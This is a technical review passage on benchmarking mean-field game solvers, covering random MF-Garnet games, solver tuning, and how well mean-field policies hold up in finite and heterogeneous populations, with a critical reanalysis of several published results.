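Eight hand-made games are a small sample, so Bench-MFG also generates random ones, called MF-Garnets. Each starts with random rewards and a random table of transitions, in which every state and action leads to a limited number of next states (the branching factor). The population then enters in one of two ways. In the additive version, the next-state probabilities are proportional to

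max(0, c · P⁰(s′ | s, a) + ρ · Σ Γ(s, a, s′, y) · μ(y)), summed over all states y

P⁰ is the original table, Γ contains random coefficients with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and c and ρ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The multiplicative version instead multiplies P⁰ by max(0, c + ρ · Σ Γ · μ), so the crowd can make a possible transition impossible but can't add a new one. Rewards also have additive and multiplicative versions.

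The table shows the average final exploitability over ten random games per setting. The first word in each heading describes the dynamics and the second the rewards. The smaller games have 5 actions and the larger ones 10, and the branching factor equals the number of actions.

| Solver | 5 states, additive / multiplicative | 5 states, multiplicative / multiplicative | 25 states, additive / additive | 25 states, multiplicative / additive |
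|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iteration | 1.65 | 0.073 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 |
| Damped iteration | 1.45 | 0.040 | 0.0009 | 0.00003 |
| Fictitious play | 0.62 | 0.012 | 0.0026 | 0.0003 |
| Policy iteration | 1.87 | 0.041 | 0.0030 | 0.0027 |
| Damped policy iteration | 2.32 | 0.32 | 0.0010 | 0.0003 |
| Policy iteration with softmax | 1.06 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Mirror descent | 2.31 | 1.01 | 1.44 | 1.47 |
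| Particle swarm | 0.23 | 0.18 | 3.86 | 4.02 |

The ranking reverses as the games get larger. Particle swarm is the best method in the first column and the worst in the last two. It adjusts one number for each combination of state and action, or 25 numbers in the small games and 250 in the larger ones, and random search works less well as that number grows.

The trend continued in a test with 400 states, 6 actions and five random games. With multiplicative dynamics and additive rewards, most of the fixed-point and policy-iteration methods stayed below 0.001, while particle swarm reached about 5.3. With additive dynamics and multiplicative rewards, most of those methods stayed below 0.02, and particle swarm reached about 5.4. Particle swarm was also the slowest there, taking 422 seconds compared with 277 for fictitious play and about 180 for the others.

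Using more particles helps only a little. In the four-room game, going from 50 to 800 particles lowered exploitability from 0.99 to 0.64 and raised the running time on an ordinary processor from 6 to 67 seconds.

The larger random games are probably easier, so plain iteration's success on them doesn't show that it is good at large games. The population's effect on a transition is a weighted average of random coefficients, which increasingly cancel out as the number of states grows. If the population is spread evenly, the standard deviation of this average is 0.45 with 5 states, 0.2 with 25 and 0.05 with 400. With 400 states, an agent's best policy hardly depends on the population, so almost any method that finds a best response will work. By the researchers' own rule, a game that plain iteration solves so well isn't a hard test. A random game with 400 states would have strong interaction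 only if the coefficients didn't cancel, for instance because agents respond to a few crowded places.

The two softmax methods probably do badly in the larger games for a different reason. When one policy is best whatever the crowd does, a method that switches straight to the best action finishes almost at once, while a softmax method still gives some probability to worse actions. A larger step size might therefore have improved mirror descent's scores considerably.

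The averages also don't show how often each method failed. In the second column, plain iteration has a mean of 0.0731 and a standard deviation of 0.2193, exactly three times as large. Three is the highest ratio possible for ten numbers that can't be negative, and it occurs only if nine of them are zero. Plain iteration therefore solved nine of the ten games and missed the tenth by 0.73. Damped policy iteration also failed in only one game, but it missed by 3.2, so its average is more than four times as high. Reporting the share of games solved alongside the mean would show that the two methods failed equally often.

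### Tuning the solvers

Most solvers have settings, such as a step size or a temperature, and the defaults a programmer chooses can determine which solver does better in a comparison. In the two-road game, fictitious play, which has no settings, reaches a mean-field exploitability of 0.031 after ten rounds from an even split. Over the same ten rounds, mirror descent does better with a step size of 0.5, reaching 0.002, but worse with a step size of 0.05, reaching only 0.153.

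MFGLib includes a tuner that searches for good settings automatically. Guo and colleagues demonstrate it on a version of rock–paper–scissors with unequal rewards:

- rock earns 2 × (share of scissors) − (share of paper)
- paper earns 4 × (share of rock) − 2 × (share of scissors)
- scissors earns 6 × (share of paper) − 3 × (share of rock)

In equilibrium, about 34% of the population plays rock, 26% paper and 40% scissors. The game isn't monotone, because moving agents from scissors to rock makes the monotonicity sum positive, so the convergence theorems for mirror descent and MF-OMI don't apply. The researchers ran both solvers for 300 rounds with default settings, used the tuner to test 50 combinations of settings for each, and ran them again. After tuning, exploitability fell much faster for both solvers.

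A comparison that uses default settings therefore partly measures how well the defaults suit the game. But tuning takes computation that the final curves leave out. Fifty trials of 300 rounds add 15,000 rounds before the tuned run of 300 begins. For a single game, running an untuned solver for longer may take less computation. Tuning is worthwhile when the same settings serve many similar games, such as a market that a regulator solves again each month with new costs. MFGLib's tuner can optimise over a set of games and can score settings by a shifted geometric mean, which gives a single bad failure less weight than an ordinary average does.

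Wibault and colleagues tried 3 combinations of settings for each solver that uses known dynamics, 81 for two of the reinforcement-learning methods and 243 for the third, a deep-learning version of mirror descent. The solvers that use known dynamics still converged fastest, which is more convincing because extra tuning can't explain their advantage.

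## What do tests on finite populations show?

Tests that give a mean-field policy to finitely many agents have mostly found that an agent gains little by deviating from it, sometimes even with only a few dozen agents. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because each test below varies either the number of agents or the differences between them, but not both.

| Test | Games | Number of agents | Differences between agents |
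|---|---|---|---|
| Yardim and He | Rock–paper–scissors, epidemic, taxis | 1,000 or 2,000, fixed in each game | Yes, varied in the epidemic |
| *Solving N-player dynamic routing games with congestion* | Two small road networks | Varied | None |
| *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* | Games with one decision | 20, 100 and 1,000 | None |
| *Mean-Field Diffuser* | Matching neighbours, a shared target, a battle | 100 to 10,000 | None within a team |

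### A thousand agents who differ

Yardim and He started from standard mean-field games and gave every agent its own parameters. In their version of rock–paper–scissors, 2,000 agents play for 10 steps. The agents differ in how much they gain from winning, lose from losing and dislike popular moves. All agents have the same dynamics, so α = 0, and β, the largest gap between an agent's rewards and the averaged rewards, is about 0.1.

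In the epidemic game, 1,000 agents decide at each of 20 steps whether to go out or isolate. They differ in how easily they catch the disease, how fast they recover and how much they dislike isolation. Both α and β are about 0.1. Isolating doesn't speed up recovery, so only healthy agents have a reason to consider it.

Yardim and He trained one common policy from simulations of all thousand or more agents and compared it with training a separate policy for each. Separate policies could in principle suit each agent exactly, but they converged poorly in both games. The common policy soon reached low exploitability and trained 60% faster.

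Measuring exploitability took about two hours per policy, compared with 5 to 20 minutes for training. The researchers searched for the best deviation with a bandit algorithm, which tries many options and concentrates on those that could still be the best.

The rock–paper–scissors test with 2,000 agents can measure the heterogeneity error, but the game has no finite-population error. An agent's reward is linear in the shares of the *other* agents in each state and choosing each action, and no agent's moves depend on the population. The expected reward is therefore the same as in the mean-field game for any number of agents. If all agents were identical, an exact mean-field equilibrium would have zero exploitability even with 20 players.

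The epidemic game has both errors, and Yardim and He used it to study the effect of heterogeneity. They solved the mean-field game with MFGLib, gave the policy to 1,000 agents, and raised α from 0 to 0.25 while keeping β at 0. They then raised β while keeping α at 0. Exploitability hardly changed until the parameter being raised reached about 0.1, then began to rise. The bound in their theorem is far too loose to predict this. With H = 20 steps and α = 0.1, its αH² term is 40 before any constant factor, but an agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 can earn at most 20.

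The flat start could have several causes. Small differences may leave everyone's best choice unchanged, or the loss may grow with the square of the difference, as it does for firms that choose a quantity. The finite-population error at N = 1,000 may also hide a small heterogeneity error. Repeating the test with 100 and 10,000 agents would help distinguish these explanations. For each level of heterogeneity, exploitability should fall as N grows and then level off at the heterogeneity error.

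The third game has 1,000 taxis, 128 steps and about a billion states. Drivers differ in what they earn in each zone and in how much they add to traffic jams. Drivers earned more on average when they all shared one neural network than when the networks also received each driver's identity or when each driver had a separate network. The comparison covers rewards but not exploitability, and a population can do well even when each member could do better by deviating, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

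### Are a few dozen drivers enough?

According to *Solving N-player dynamic routing games with congestion*, the mean-field approximation is generally very accurate once there are more than a few dozen vehicles. The evidence comes from two small road networks where all drivers share a starting point, destination and departure time.

The first, the Pigou network, has two roads. One always takes 2 units of time, and the other takes 1 + 2x, where x is the share of drivers who use it. In the mean-field equilibrium, every driver tosses a coin to choose a road. With N drivers, a driver's own car makes the second road slower than the first by 1/N on average, so always taking the first road saves 1/(2N) compared with tossing a coin. With 20 drivers, the saving is 0.025 units, or just over 1% of the trip.

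On this network, the mean-field approximation is more accurate than the paper's formula suggests. The formula gives an exploitability of 0.088 for 20 drivers, because it assumes a driver can pick the better road after learning what everyone else chose. The paper's definition of a policy rules this out, since drivers see only their own location, waiting time and destination. The formula's value also shrinks as 1/√N, while the true exploitability shrinks as 1/N. With 100 drivers, the formula gives 0.040 and the true value is 0.005.

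The second, the Braess network, has five roads connecting four points, A to D. Roads AB and CD each take 1 + x, where x is the share of drivers on that road, AC and BD each take 2, and BC takes 0.25. In equilibrium, half of the drivers take A–B–C–D, a quarter take A–B–D and a quarter take A–C–D, and all three trips take 3.75. The researchers consider the mean-field policy almost a Nash equilibrium when there are more than 30 drivers, and they call an average possible saving of 0.05 an excellent result.

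That result depends on when the cars reach C. In this model, a car's travel time on a road is fixed when it enters and depends on how many cars are on the road at that moment. In the mean-field equilibrium, the cars from B and the cars coming directly from A reach C at exactly the same time, so each group adds to the other's delay on CD. With finitely many drivers, the number on AB varies, so the cars from B arrive slightly early or late, and whichever group arrives first enters CD without being delayed by the other.

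If each driver in a large population picks a route at the start with the equilibrium probabilities, drivers on A–C–D arrive first about half the time and find only a quarter of all cars on CD, including themselves. Otherwise they find three quarters. Their trip takes 3.5 on average, compared with 3.625 on A–B–C–D and 3.75 on A–B–D. The average over all drivers is 3.625, so always taking A–C–D saves about 0.125, or 3% of the trip, however many drivers there are. The lower figure of 0.05 is possible if the calculation rounds arrival times, so that cars arriving almost together count as arriving together.

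The paper also has two examples with drivers who differ, which it handles by making the destination part of the state. In one, 250 cars with two destinations leave at different times, and the paper shows only the mean-field solution. In the other, 14,000 cars cross a 76-road model of Sioux Falls, half in each direction, and the researchers say that exploitability can't be computed for that many players.

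The Sioux Falls solver also stopped before reaching equilibrium. Its mean-field exploitability was 1.55 on a trip of 27.5, or almost 6%, which is a larger share than the finite-population error in either small network. The experiments therefore support the claim about a few dozen vehicles well for identical drivers on two parallel roads, but they don't establish it for mixed traffic or larger networks.

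### Agents who learn separately

The experiments in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* also use identical payoffs, but each agent learns its own policy through repeated play. The most that any agent could gain by changing only its own policy was smaller in larger populations.

For an exact mean-field equilibrium that everyone shares, the paper proves that exploitability is at most

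4L/√N + (2√2 + 4) · L/N

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the payoffs. The Pigou network makes it possible to compare this bound with an exact value. There, L = √2 in the distance that the theorem uses.

| Drivers | Bound | True exploitability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.75 | 0.025 | 70 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.005 | 132 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.0005 | 377 |

The gap widens because travel times are linear. The bound has to cover games with kinks, where the error really does shrink as 1/√N.

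Learning adds an error that also depends on N. If agents see only the payoff of the action they took, the paper's bound on exploitability after T rounds is of order N^(3/4)/√T + N^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. Going from 20 to 1,000 agents without increasing the first term takes about 350 times as many rounds. A test with learning agents measures the learning error and the finite-population error together, so it can't show how fast the finite-population error shrinks.

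### Up to 10,000 agents

*Mean-Field Diffuser* tests the widest range of population sizes: 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000. In the Ising game, agents on a grid choose between two values and earn more when they match their nearest neighbours. In Gaussian Squeeze, all agents share a reward that depends on their combined actions. In Battle, two teams fight on a map. The policy is obtained by training a neural network on recorded play to maximise the population's average reward, rather than by solving for a mean-field equilibrium.

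To estimate exploitability, the researchers trained three deviating policies with different methods, using 50,000 simulated runs, and kept the largest gain. As N grew, exploitability fell as N^(−0.49) in Ising, N^(−0.51) in Gaussian Squeeze and N^(−0.46) in Battle, close to the theoretical 1/√N. With 10,000 agents, normalised exploitability was below 0.02 in the first two games and below 0.05 in Battle. The Battle figure is for a whole team changing its policy at once, which is very different from one small agent deviating.

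These levels are hard to interpret because the normalisation divides the gain by r_max · H/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest reward in one step and H is the planning horizon. A discounted total can't exceed r_max/(1 − γ), so two policies can differ by at most 2/H on this scale. For Gaussian Squeeze, with H = 50, the maximum is 0.04, so a score just below 0.02 could be almost half the worst possible score. For Battle, with H = 100, the maximum is 0.02, but the paper reports higher values, so the calculation for Battle must differ from the stated formula.

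The exponents don't depend on the divisor, but they conflict with another result. The researchers find that between 0.012 and 0.038 of the exploitability comes from training error and doesn't shrink with N. Suppose the total is 0.020 with 10,000 agents and 0.012 of it is constant. If the remaining 0.008 follows 1/√N, it would be 0.08 with 100 agents, for a total of 0.092. A curve fitted to these two totals would fall only as N^(−0.33). An exponent near −0.5 makes sense if the researchers subtracted the constant part before fitting, or if that part is smaller than they report.

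Even a genuine 1/√N decline in exploitability could have causes other than the mean-field approximation. An Ising agent responds only to its nearest neighbours, whose number doesn't grow with the population, so their randomness doesn't average out. Each training set contains 1,000 recorded episodes at every population size, so 10,000 agents provide 100 times as many individual trajectories as 100 agents, and better training alone could lower exploitability.

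The map in Battle may have changed too. The map described has 45 × 45 = 2,025 cells, and agents can't enter an occupied cell, so the largest populations need a bigger one. If the map didn't grow in proportion to the number of agents, crowding also changed.

In a comparison of ten methods, the normalised exploitability of six rose slowly as the population size N grew. Some of these methods model each agent separately, and others model all agents jointly. Adding agents reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't bring a badly trained policy closer to equilibrium.

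### Scores that leave out the finite population

Some applications report only mean-field exploitability. *Who Restores the Peg?* (Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) models how traders restore the price of a stablecoin, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar, after it falls. In the baseline, 85% of the population are retail traders, who trade only on exchanges, and 15% are arbitrageurs, who can also exchange tokens for dollars with the issuer. The model is fitted to three episodes from 2022 and 2023.

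Arbitrageurs' exploitability is about 0.0001 of their total cost in stable periods, 0.001 while the price is falling, and a few hundredths during the recovery. Mohanty and Krishnamachari take this as evidence of a close approximation to a Nash equilibrium. But they keep the price path fixed when a trader deviates, so the result would be the same for any number of arbitrageurs.

Real arbitrageurs move the price when they trade. If every arbitrageur in the baseline model redeems one unit through the first of the model's two redemption channels, the price changes by 0.3 in the model's units. Each arbitrageur contributes 0.03 if there are ten of them and 0.0003 if there are 1,000. One of ten arbitrageurs might gain by trading more slowly, so that it moves the price less against itself. Mean-field exploitability leaves out this gain, as well as differences within the two groups, because all retail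 traders in the model have the same costs.

The model fits past prices with an average error of 0.0128, compared with 0.0158 for the best of three standard statistical models. This supports using it to study prices, but a model can predict a total well and still give most individuals a poor policy, as the example with the average driver showed. The low mean-field exploitability shows only that the solver came close to solving the model.

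### What a weak best response can hide

A weak search for deviations makes exploitability look too low and can also change how it appears to depend on N. If the search finds 80% of the gain at every population size, the measured rate is correct. But gains usually shrink as the population grows, and smaller gains are harder to find among random fluctuations.

Suppose the true exploitability is N^(−1/4), but the search finds only a fraction N^(−1/4) of it. The measured exploitability is then 1/√N, which appears to confirm the theory. With 10,000 agents, the search would measure 0.01 when the true value is 0.1.

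Using several search methods reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In *Mean-Field Diffuser*, two of the three methods each found at least 94% of the gain that the third found. All three could still miss the same deviation, for example one that brings a reward only after many steps.

When agents differ, a test's result also depends on which agents are tested. If 10 out of 1,000 agents could gain a lot by deviating, a researcher who tests 20 agents at random has about an 82% chance of missing all 10. Testing the agents whose parameters are furthest from their group's average is more likely to find them, although an agent with ordinary parameters can also have a lot to gain if it starts in an unusual state.
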